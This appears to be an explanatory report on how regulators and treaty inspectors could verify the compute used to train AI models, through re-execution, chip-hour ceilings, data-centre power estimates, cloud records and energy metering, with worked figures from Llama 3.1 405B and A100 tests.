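A verifiable data order works best when the whole dataset exists before training starts, because the seed depends on every item. In reinforcement learning, the model generates new answers as it learns, so nobody can hash them in advance. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to this kind of training.

Their protocol does allow data to arrive in large batches, with a new seed for each. A developer that generated a very large set of answers before each round of training might be able to use this version. The version would not work with small batches, because the operator could try many orders until one suited it. Ten answers, for example, have only about 3.6 million possible orders.

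Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data. A verifier could give a saved state of the model a random sample of the original prompts and see whether it produces the declared answers. They think hardware randomness can be controlled with little overhead when a model is only generating answers, so this comparison should be stricter than one between trained models.

This would also help with a gap in the compute total. The Commission's total includes answers that the developer generated and discarded, but a verifier who repeats the training uses only the answers that were kept, and can't tell from the result whether there were others. Repeating the pre-training also doesn't show which text came from another model. Records of data generation need their own checks, and the verifier still has to establish that the operator has declared all the data generation.

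### When the declared work was less than claimed

An operator can also overstate the compute behind a genuine result. Suppose a verifier knows that a group of chips performed 2 × 10^25 operations, and the operator attributes them all to one declared job. If the job took only 10^25, the operator could have used the other 10^25 for a secret run. Re-execution might confirm every result of the declared job without revealing the overstatement, because different amounts of work can lead to the same result.

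Baker and colleagues describe several ways to inflate a declaration and propose a different check for each. An operator might count essentially the same job more than once, include calculations that serve no purpose, or obtain the declared results with less compute than it reported.

The verifier can check for repeated jobs by searching the declarations for exact and near duplicates. It can require these to be rare because an honest operator would normally store a result and reuse it.

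To find needless calculations, the verifier has to inspect the code. Compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a chip, can identify some calculations that don't affect the result, and an AI model that understands code could look for others. The verifier could also require the operator to keep the forward pass, backward pass and parameter update in separate parts of the program, then substitute its own backward pass, which would limit where the operator could hide unusual code. Baker and colleagues still think needless calculations are the hardest of these problems, and inspectors could easily mistake an unfamiliar but legitimate technique for padding.

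Recomputing intermediate values helps a verifier detect shortcuts that use less compute. A shortcut that correctly predicts a model's final output is less likely to also reproduce the values passed between its layers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning that divides the model into blocks of layers, records the values passed between them and gives the client their hashes. The client can later choose a few layers and training steps to check. A secure area of a processor, isolated from the rest of the machine, then repeats only that part of the calculation, so the client can check a large model without repeating a full training step.

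### Checking a secret model

To repeat a segment, the verifier needs the model's parameters, its training data and its code. Few companies would give these to a regulator without strong safeguards, and a government would be even less willing to give them to a rival.

In principle, a developer could avoid handing over private data by supplying a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that a calculation gives a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing the data. It would also cover the whole calculation, so the verifier would not have to rely on sampling. But producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself. Even at a hypothetical overhead of only tenfold, proving a run of 10^25 operations would require another 10^26.

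In 2023, Shavit ruled out cryptographic methods for large training runs because of their "large efficiency penalties". In 2026, Su and colleagues still described these methods as costly and difficult to deploy at scale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Shavit instead proposed that both sides agree on a neutral computer cluster where they could run the checks.

Both sides would inspect the equipment in such a trusted cluster and control access to it, and the cluster would have no outside network connection. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could give the verifier only hashes during normal work and bring the full files to the cluster for an audit. The verifier would learn whether the segments matched without taking the model or data away.

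The cluster could be much smaller than the one that trained the model. At the speed Meta reached with Llama 3.1 405B, 1,000 H100s could repeat 60 segments of 100 steps in about a week. With segments of 1,000 steps, the same check would take more than two months. If the segments are too long, the operator could repeat a chosen segment on its own chips and save states more often, so the verifier would have to check only parts of it. The trusted chips must also be similar enough to the operator's to give comparable results, which could be difficult if the operator uses a chip design it doesn't sell.

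Getting two rivals to trust the same machines is a harder problem. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side would worry that the other had tampered with the chips to steal secrets or falsify the comparison. The problem is milder for a domestic regulator, because it can require access and penalise a company that refuses.

### Judging compute from performance

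A much rougher check needs no re-execution. A verifier can use scaling laws to estimate the training compute from the model's loss. It can also test whether the saved states improve along a plausible curve. If the model performs unusually well for the declared compute, the declaration could be too low, and if it performs unusually poorly, the declaration could be too high.

Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute, so it is difficult to infer compute from performance. For example, if the loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, using four times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 7%. Shavit concluded from this kind of relationship that missing a violation of less than a factor of two may have limited consequences, since the extra compute improves the model so little.

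Better algorithms make the inference even less reliable. In this example, an improvement that lowers the loss by 5% without using more compute has the same effect as multiplying compute by about 2.8. An honestly declared run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would look like one of 2.5 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. An operator with a better method than the verifier knows about could also reach the expected performance with less compute than it declared.

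The verifier could update its predictions as methods improve, but developers often keep their best methods secret. Baker and colleagues also caution that scaling laws are imprecise and may hold only for certain kinds of training. Erben and colleagues note that the link between training compute and performance is even weaker for models that reason at length before answering. A surprising score is therefore weak evidence that the declared compute is wrong, though it is a good reason to repeat more segments of the run.

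## What limit do the number of chips and the elapsed time set?

A chip cannot compute faster than its peak rate. A verifier who knows how many chips an operator had, and for how long, can therefore work out the most compute the operator could have used, without seeing the model, the data or the code. The formula is

C = chips × peak rate × time × utilisation

Time is in seconds, and utilisation is the average share of the peak rate that the chips achieve. Setting utilisation to 1 gives a ceiling, which is the most those chips could have done. Setting it to a realistic value such as 0.4 gives an estimate, which may be too high or too low. If the ceiling is below a threshold, the run must have stayed below it too, but a ceiling above the threshold doesn't prove that the run exceeded it.

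### The ceiling for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta reports 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, and an H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in BF16. The ceiling is

(30.84 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This limit is almost three times the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that the training plan implies. It is also slightly above the American threshold of 10^26, so a verifier who knew only the chip-hours could not rule out that Meta had crossed it.

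An assumed utilisation gives a more useful range:

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Low end for language models, Erben and colleagues | 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | Low end for large runs, Epoch AI | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 41% | Llama Team's own measurement | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | High end for large runs, Epoch AI | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 60% | High end for language models, Erben and colleagues | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
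| 100% | Ceiling | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

All the estimates below the ceiling put the run between the EU and American thresholds. The estimate for 41% is 18% above Meta's declared figure, but the gap has innocent explanations. The chip-hours may cover more than pre-training, the declared figure appears to leave out attention, and the 41% describes steady work in one configuration.

The verifier only has to know that average utilisation was below 91% to rule out 10^26 FLOP. That is easy to believe, since Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single GPU, which never has to wait for other chips. But the argument then depends on what engineers have managed so far rather than on a hardware limit. It also assumes that the run used BF16. An H100 is twice as fast in FP8, which would raise the ceiling to 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The verifier would then have to show that average utilisation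 was below 46%, which is not far above the 41% that Meta reached in BF16.

The peak rate itself depends on the chip's clock frequency. The published BF16 peak of an H100 implies a clock frequency of about 1,830 MHz, and a chip with a faster clock would exceed that peak in proportion. In the test by Pedersen and colleagues, the clock stayed well below this frequency, so the possibility of a faster clock matters only when the ceiling is within a few per cent of a legal limit.

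### Small clusters and large ones

The ceiling is most useful for small operators. At their BF16 peak, 1,000 H100s perform 9.89 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so to reach the EU threshold they need

10^25 ÷ (9.89 × 10^17) ≈ 1.01 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 117 days

An operator that had these chips for 90 days, and no others, could not have used 10^25 BF16 FLOP to train a model. The verifier doesn't need to know how efficiently the chips ran, and the operator can't change this limit by lying about the model.

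The time falls quickly as clusters grow:

| H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP at BF16 peak | At FP8 peak | At 40% of BF16 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 117 days | 59 days | 293 days |
| 2,048 | 57 days | 29 days | 143 days |
| 16,384 | 7 days | 3.6 days | 18 days |
| 100,000 | 28 hours | 14 hours | 2.9 days |

The larger sizes correspond to real clusters. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) for its V3 model, and a cluster that xAI built in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. They estimate that leading training runs usually last two to four months. Even the 2,048-chip cluster could exceed 10^25 operations in two months at its peak rate, so the ceiling would not show that a run on it stayed below that level.

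The same paper reports that researchers think training runs are unlikely ever to last more than a year. If so, an operator needs at least 160 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP, even if the chips run at their full FP8 rate all year. A regulator can therefore disregard operators with fewer chips, if the count is complete and the chips are no faster than H100s.

For the largest companies, an upper limit based on all the chips they own is almost useless. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about eight hours at their peak BF16 rate. To learn anything about one model, the verifier has to count only the chips and days used for its training run, or check how much of the company's total capacity the declared work accounts for.

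### The peak rate depends on the number format

For Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, the choice of peak rate can change the ceiling by a factor of 32:

| A100 format | Peak rate, operations per second | Ceiling for 10 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, on the ordinary arithmetic units | 19.5 × 10^12 | 7.0 × 10^23 |
| TF32, a shortened form of FP32 for the tensor cores | 156 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
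| BF16 or FP16 | 312 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| BF16 or FP16 with sparsity, as advertised | 624 × 10^12 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The same chip-hours give a limit well under the EU threshold in FP32 and slightly over it in BF16. A verifier who doesn't know the format has to use the peak rate of the fastest one the chip supports, because otherwise the run could exceed the calculated limit. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend that estimates for jobs in different formats sharing a chip use the peak rate of the smallest format, accepting that the total may be too high.

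People who want a best estimate have to guess the format instead. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers trained it for a week on one V100, an older Nvidia chip. They did not report the format or whether they used the tensor cores, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. For ImageGPT, OpenAI reported only about 2,500 V100-days of training. Epoch AI assumed FP16, because a large company trained the model in 2020, and a utilisation of 30%:

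2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Here 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The chip-time was reported, but the peak rate and the utilisation depend on Epoch AI's judgement.

Many runs now mix formats, and a simple average of the peak rates gives the wrong effective peak for the run. Suppose half of a run's operations are in BF16 and half in FP8, which is twice as fast. The FP8 half takes half as long as the BF16 half, so at full speed the whole run takes 75% of the time it would need in BF16 alone. The effective peak is therefore 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33 times the BF16 rate, whereas averaging the two rates gives 1.5 times.

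The advertised rate for sparsity includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The chip executes no more operations per second than it does without sparsity, so if a rule counts only executed operations, the ceiling for BF16 is still the ordinary peak of 312 × 10^12 operations per second. Using 624 × 10^12 would make the ceiling twice as high as it should be.

For sparse models, Erben and colleagues tell providers to use the corresponding sparse peak rate. They also tell providers not to count operations on zeros, but the advertised sparse rate includes those operations. The two instructions are consistent only if providers use a rate that excludes them. Epoch AI avoids this problem by treating sparsity as relevant only when a model is answering requests, although Erben and colleagues say it saves computation in training too.

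The A100 can also perform 624 × 10^12 operations per second in INT8, but these are integer operations, not floating-point operations. Epoch AI counts integer operations for older models that relied on them. The European Commission's rule that all formats count equally refers to "floating-point precision", so it is unclear whether integer operations count. A treaty to limit compute would need to state explicitly that they do, because otherwise an operator could try to avoid the limit by using integer arithmetic.

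### How much of the peak do real runs reach?

Newer chips do not necessarily run closer to their peak speed, because they still have to wait for data from memory. According to Epoch AI, memory speed has improved more slowly than processing speed.

Published utilization figures vary widely. Epoch AI collected values of about 25% for GPT-3, 33% in OpenAI's early estimates of training compute, 43–52% for runs whose researchers tried hard to raise utilization, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. It then suggested assuming 30% for large language models. Its later guidance gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. The 20–60% range that Erben and colleagues use also comes from a 2022 analysis.

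Newer measurements do not show a steady improvement. The Llama Team reported 38–43% in 2024, but the Nvidia jobs that Pedersen and colleagues examined, many of them small, averaged about 25%, and the run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* reached 18%, below the 20–60% range. These runs used different models, chips and formats, so the figures are not a fair comparison of engineering skill, but they show that a verifier who assumes 40% for an unfamiliar run could overstate its compute by a factor of two.

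Breakdowns explain little of this variation. A GPU failed about every three hours during the training of Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by only about 1%.

Reinforcement learning makes utilisation harder to guess. A model generates answers one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Unless the chips work on many answers at once, they spend much of their time waiting for memory. Some may also sit idle until the longest answers are finished. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a run's chip-hours go to generating answers at 10% utilisation and the other half to training at 40%. The average is 25%, so an analyst who applied the training figure to the whole run would overstate the compute by 60%. The ceiling doesn't depend on these percentages.

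### The hardware-based method in EU guidance

The hardware-based method in the European Commission's guidelines uses the same formula. If the number of chips changes during the run, the provider calculates each period separately and adds up the results. Suppose a provider uses 8,000 H100s for 20 days and then 16,000 for 40 days. That makes 800,000 chip-days, and at 40% utilisation in BF16 the total is about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Applying the larger number of chips to all 60 days would overstate the total by 20%.

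For a mixture of chip types, the guidelines use an average peak rate, weighted by the number of chips of each type. This is exact only if all types run for the same time at the same utilisation. Older chips may finish earlier or run less efficiently, so a careful provider would also calculate each type separately.

The estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. In one of the annex's worked examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20%, the result would be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, still above the Commission's criterion of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

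The other example is an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours. A peak of 300 × 10^12 FLOP/s and the same 50% give about 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the criterion, but 40% would give 0.86 × 10^23, just below it. The annex gives no measurement to support the 50%, so whether this model exceeds the criterion depends on an assumption.

The 30% error margin limits which utilisation figure a provider can assume. If it assumes 40%, its total is accurate enough as long as the real utilisation was between 28% and 52%, which covers all of Epoch AI's typical range. No single figure would keep the error within 30% across the wider range of 20–60%, because the top of that range is three times the bottom. A provider whose utilisation could fall anywhere in that range has to measure it.

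The type of utilisation also matters, because the guidelines list "GPU utilisation" as an input without defining it. A provider that wants to leave out recomputation, as the guidelines allow, should enter MFU rather than tensor core activity, which includes recomputation.

### Where do the chip counts and times come from?

The operator's inventory is the most direct source for the number of chips. Erben and colleagues propose that providers report the number and type of chips in the cluster, the duration and the measured utilisation for each phase of training. They suggest letting providers submit averages, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips a failure occurs about every half hour and nobody could usefully read the separate logs. Averages are adequate for an estimate if the operator is honest, but to set an upper limit, a verifier that doubts the operator would want the list of chips and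 would count every hour between two inspections unless it had proof that the chips were off.

Purchase records are harder to falsify because they come from someone other than the operator. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could require chip sellers to disclose large transactions and combine these disclosures with companies' public announcements. A sale shows that a company acquired chips, but not when it installed them or whether it later resold them. A regulator can still calculate an upper limit on compute by assuming that every chip started work on the day it was delivered.

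When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider already has the relevant records because it needs them for billing. Erben and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues for regulators to obtain information from cloud providers about the type and amount of work their customers run. A customer that has tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network for a long period is probably training a large model. The regulator could calculate the amount of work from the peak rate, the hours and an assumed utilisation, or from records of the data traffic between chips.

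Only the calculation that sets utilisation to 1 gives a true upper bound on the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues describe both calculations as giving only an upper bound, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. But the first calculation uses an assumed utilisation, which the customer may exceed. If the regulator assumes 40% and the customer achieves 50% while training the whole time, the run will be a quarter larger than the calculated bound.

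Cloud records are also much less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, because the company is then supplying evidence about itself. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate or would have to enforce its law abroad. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for the records and presents them as proof of compliance. An innocent developer whose records set a low ceiling on its compute would have good reason to do this.

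### Inferring the number of chips from a building

If nobody will supply a chip count, an outsider can estimate one from the power capacity of the data centre. This is the amount of electricity the site can deliver, which may appear in permits or company documents, and it differs from the power that the chips actually draw during a run. Epoch AI has a formula for the power that a group of chips requires, which we can turn round:

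chips = site power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × PUE)

The server overhead covers the other equipment in each server, such as ordinary processors and fans. Epoch AI sets it at 1.82, based on Nvidia's standard server for eight H100s, which draws 10.2 kW, of which the chips account for 5.6 kW. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, so it accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI uses 1.08 for 2025, based largely on Google's disclosures.

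An H100 is rated at 700 W, so it needs about 700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,376 W of site capacity. A 100 MW data centre could therefore power about 73,000 H100s. Their combined peak rate would be 7.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in BF16, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in 16 days.

The chip count is sensitive to the assumptions. A less efficient 100 MW site, with a PUE of 1.3, could power only about 60,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten use a simpler rule of about 10,000 H100s for every 10 MW, which gives 100,000. If all the electricity could go to the chips, the site would support 143,000 of them at full power. An operator might also install more chips and run each below its rated power, or use a newer type that performs more operations per watt. A verifier can therefore use site capacity to estimate the computing power inside, but can set an upper limit only by making pessimistic assumptions about all of these factors.

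Epoch AI has used public evidence of this kind to catalogue the largest AI data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it looked for candidate sites in public sources and earlier research, then confirmed the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogue covered sites with about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, so a government with access to utility and customs records could presumably find many more. But at this coverage, the number of chips at known sites is far too low to be an upper limit for the world, and may not be one for a single large company.

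### Limits on speed instead of total operations

Some proposed treaties limit how many operations per second a group of chips can perform. An inspector could check such a limit in one visit, by counting the chips and looking up their peak rate, without having to establish how long they ran. Koopmanschap and Barten list three proposals with thresholds of this kind, by Miotti and colleagues, by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues. The conversions to H100s below use the BF16 rate:

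| Proposal | Licensing or monitoring starts at | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No speed limit |

A speed limit caps total compute only if time is limited too. Both Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would also prohibit training with more than 10^27 FLOP. If the speed limit applies to the whole cluster that trains a model, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit would need more than three years at its peak speed to reach that total. No normal run lasts that long, so checking the number of chips would be enough. A cluster at Aguirre's limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days, so inspectors would also have to track time.

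Scher and colleagues set much lower totals, requiring monitoring from 10^22 FLOP and prohibiting runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at their BF16 peak could reach the lower total in about a week but would need two years to reach the higher one. Their chip threshold therefore protects well against a prohibited run on a single small cluster, but much less well against a run that should have been monitored.

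Any limit in FLOP/s has to name a number format. A limit of 10^19 FLOP/s allows about 10,000 H100s if it is measured in BF16, but only about 5,000 if it is measured in FP8. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report the existence and location of clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s, as Erben and colleagues note. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would have exceeded that threshold if officials used the FP8 rate, but not if they used the BF16 rate.

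### Adding up chips in different places

A ceiling covers only the chips included in the calculation. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s from each of three cloud providers for 60 days. Each provider can truthfully report that its chips could have performed at most 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP in BF16, about half the EU threshold. All 3,000 chips together could have performed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

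The developer could use the three sites without connecting them during training. It could train at one, save the model and continue at the next. It could also use two of them to generate private synthetic data, which counts toward the EU total, and train at the third. Someone therefore has to add up each customer's ceilings across sites.

That requires knowing who the customer is. Erben and colleagues discuss know-your-customer rules, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, that would make cloud providers identify anyone who rents more than a certain amount of compute. The records could include the customer's corporate structure and ultimate owners, which would help a regulator see that three apparently separate companies belong to one developer. The regulator would also have to avoid counting the same chips twice, for instance when a company rents chips and then rents them out again.

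The regulator can't count chips it doesn't know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

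The missing chips are probably spread over many owners, but even some of them in one place could matter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner is actively concealing them. A facility with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at its BF16 peak. To state a ceiling for a whole country, an inspectorate would have to add at least that much to the total for the chips it knew about.

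## How closely does energy use reveal the number of operations?

Every operation a chip executes uses some electricity, so a verifier who meters the chips' power supply learns something about how much they computed, and not only the maximum they could have computed at peak rates. The meter can sit outside the servers, so its readings don't pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. Converting joules into operations is difficult because the energy per operation varies a great deal and the operator controls most of the causes of that variation.

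### From joules to operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple model of a chip's power:

P = r × F + P₀

P is the power in watts, or joules per second. F is the number of operations the chip executes per second, and r is the energy per operation, usually a few picojoules (1 pJ is 10^−12 joules). P₀ is the overhead power, which the chip draws whether or not it is computing.

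Many workloads fit the same energy total because r and F appear only as a product. A chip that performs 10^14 operations per second at 2 pJ each draws 200 W above its overhead, and so does one that performs 2 × 10^14 at 1 pJ each. A more accurate meter would not help distinguish them.

Suppose an Nvidia A100 averages 300 W for an hour. It uses 300 × 3,600 = 1.08 million joules. The number of operations is this total divided by the energy per operation, for which Kimpson and colleagues measured the following ranges:

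| What the verifier knows | Energy per operation | Operations in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| The chip worked in FP16 | 1.10–2.19 pJ | 4.9–9.8 × 10^17 |
| Nothing about the format | 0.786–19.5 pJ | 0.55–13.7 × 10^17 |

If the format is unknown, the highest possible count is about 25 times the lowest. Knowing the format reduces this ratio to two, which is still too wide for the European Commission's 30% margin because no single estimate is within 30% of both 4.9 and 9.8.

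The calculation assumes that the chip computes throughout the hour. If it computed for 45 minutes and idled at 80 W for the other 15, the idle time would account for about 7% of the energy, and the counts would be about 7% too high. The length of the period also helps to narrow the range. The fastest FP16 rate in these tests was about 247 trillion operations per second, or 8.9 × 10^17 in an hour, and the chip would have to run about 10% faster than that to reach the top of the FP16 range.

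An operation count estimated from energy use also includes any operations used to recompute activations, and the meter reading doesn't show how many to subtract for the EU total.

### What changes the energy per operation?

A chip uses energy when its circuits switch between 0 and 1, which charges and discharges tiny amounts of capacitance. Kimpson and colleagues derive the energy per operation from the standard formula for this switching:

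r = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations per cycle and V is the supply voltage. The clock frequency cancels out, because a faster clock raises the power and the operation rate by the same factor. It still matters indirectly, since chips need a higher voltage to run at higher frequencies.

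To measure the variation, the researchers multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six sets of values. Each measurement lasted about 1.5 seconds. They read the energy from a counter on the chip and divided it by the number of operations, which they knew from the matrix sizes.

| Property of the work | Highest ÷ lowest energy per operation |
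|---|---|
| Number format, from INT8 to FP32 | 13.5 |
| Values in the matrices | 1.88 |
| Whether the data stayed in memory on the chip | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

The number format has the largest effect because shorter numbers use less circuitry and let the chip perform more operations per cycle. The values matter because multiplying varied numbers changes many more bits than multiplying zeros. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that power on an A100 could vary by up to 67% between 64-bit multiplications of the same size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) adds that the multiplication with higher power was also about 4% slower, so it used roughly 1.74 times as much energy per operation. It also cites a 2024 study that found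 differences approaching 40% on an A100 and repeated selected tests on three other GPU models, including the H100.

Data movement had little effect in the A100 tests because large matrix multiplications use each number many times after loading it. It can matter more on newer chips. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found that moving data took 17.9% of the energy used by an 8-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B200. They rewrote the kernel to move less data, which cut the total energy for the same multiplication by about 5.5%. An operator can therefore change the conversion from joules to operations by improving its software, without intending to hide anything.

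The same experiments show why power readings are least informative when chips are busiest. Large matrix multiplications often push a B200 to its power limit of about 1,000 W. The chip then lowers its clock and voltage to get back within it, so it draws the same power whether or not its software is efficient. The more efficient kernel ran about 5% faster than the best standard one without drawing more power.

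A chip's energy use is quite predictable when its operations and data transfers are known. The model by Liu and colleagues predicted the B200's energy use from measured counts of arithmetic operations and data transfers, with an average error of 0.69%. A verifier with only a power meter has to do the reverse and estimate the counts from the energy.

### How accurate are estimates for ordinary training jobs?

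If the operator isn't trying to mislead anyone, the verifier can run known workloads on the same hardware and use them to calibrate the conversion. A researcher tested this in 2026 on two very small systems. The first was a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small Nvidia GPU. The estimator combined readings of power and memory activity in the formula

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

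The researcher ran 21 short training jobs on small language models, and PyTorch calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the tensors. The researcher used 14 jobs to set the constants in the formula and the other seven to test it, and repeated this for 200 random splits of the jobs. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits the estimate for at least one test job was off by more than 10%.

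The second system had two V100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, connected by a fast link. It ran 88 different training jobs ten times each, all in FP16. The researcher added the traffic between the two GPUs as a third signal and tried several estimators:

| Estimator | Median error on jobs not used for calibration |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power only | 12.9% |
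| Small neural network with all three signals | 10.4% |

The additional signals made the formula slightly worse, possibly because the memory reading gives the share of time the memory was busy, which is only a rough guide to how much data moved. The median error of 10.4% is well within the Commission's 30% margin, but the conditions were favourable, since all the jobs used one format and a similar type of model, and the calibration used the same two GPUs.

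The researcher then altered the jobs to try to mislead the estimators, using at most twice the normal GPU time. The most effective change raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. An error of that size would make a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP look like one of 0.94 × 10^25, just under the EU threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary jobs but also the easiest to mislead. One person designed both the estimators and the attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how well a determined opponent would do at misleading them.

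### How much work could the operator hide?

Kimpson and colleagues calculate a limit that holds against any choice the operator makes within the ranges they measured. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier would have to establish in some other way, such as re-execution. The energy used over a period is then

E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_u × C_u) + E₀

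C_d and C_u are the numbers of declared and undeclared operations, r_d and r_u are their average energies per operation, and E₀ is the overhead energy.

The verifier can object only if the total is higher than honest work could explain. The declared work might legitimately have used the most energy in its range, r_max, with the highest overhead. If it actually used the least, r_min, with the lowest overhead, the difference is available for undeclared work. Dividing this spare energy by the lowest possible energy per undeclared operation gives the largest amount of work it could support:

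C_u ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C_d + ΔE₀] ÷ r_u

ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead energy.

To compare chips and periods of different sizes, the researchers divide by C_max, the most operations the chip could perform in the period in the declared format. The share of this capacity that the declared work takes up is the declared utilisation, h = C_d ÷ C_max. The limit set by energy becomes

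β_en(h) = h × (r_max − r_min) ÷ r_u + ΔE₀ ÷ (r_u × C_max)

This limit rises with h, because more declared work means more uncertainty about how much energy it should have used.

The undeclared work must also fit in the chip's remaining time. Declared work takes at least a share h of the time, so the chip can perform at most (1 − h)γ machine capacities of undeclared work, where γ is the peak rate in the undeclared format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. On an A100, γ is 2 if the undeclared work uses INT8 and the declared work uses FP16. This second limit falls as h rises.

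Both limits apply, so the largest amount of undeclared work that the meter cannot rule out is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[β_en(h), (1 − h)γ]

A β of 0.5 means the chip could have done undeclared work equal to half its full capacity for the period. β can exceed 1 because the undeclared work may use a faster format than the one used to measure capacity.

### The result on an A100

For declared work, Kimpson and colleagues used their FP16 range of 1.10–2.19 pJ, assuming the verifier had confirmed the format. To find the range of overhead, they measured the chip's power in five idle states, from before any program had started to just after heavy work. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 W. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for this chip's energy counter, so they allowed for a 5% error, which widened the range to 59.8–101.0 W, a span of 41.2 W.

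To measure the energy per undeclared operation, the researchers took a ten-second period with a fixed amount of declared work, added more and more operations, and measured how much the energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the figure, because the total includes overhead power that the chip draws anyway. Each added operation took about 0.53 pJ in INT8 and 0.77 pJ in FP16. For the calculation, the researchers used the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 0.51 and 0.76 pJ.

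With undeclared work in INT8, the two limits are:

| Declared utilisation, h | Limit set by energy | Limit set by capacity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case, where the two limits cross, is 1.16 machine capacities. An A100 has a capacity of about 1.1 × 10^18 FP16 operations per hour, so the verifier could not rule out 1.3 × 10^18 undeclared operations in that hour. The operator chooses the declared utilisation, so a verifier who relies only on the meter and the confirmed format has to assume the worst case.

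The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It sets the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work each to the value that leaves the most room for hidden computation, and there may be no real chip that can reach all three at once. It also uses published peak rates, and with the speeds the researchers achieved, the worst case would be 0.91.

In a test on another A100, the researchers showed that undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 machine capacities could pass the energy check. The true worst case for this chip, within the ranges they measured, therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Even at 0.41, a verifier could not treat a normal-looking electricity total as evidence that a chip did only its declared work.

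### What more information could achieve

Kimpson and colleagues then recalculate the worst case with additional information or assumptions. Each row keeps the conditions of the rows above it:

| Addition | Condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|---|
| Meter reading and confirmed format | The declared work ran, and in FP16 | 1.16 |
| Re-execution of the declared work | The verifier knows the clock setting and memory use, and its own chips use nearly the same energy | 0.34 |
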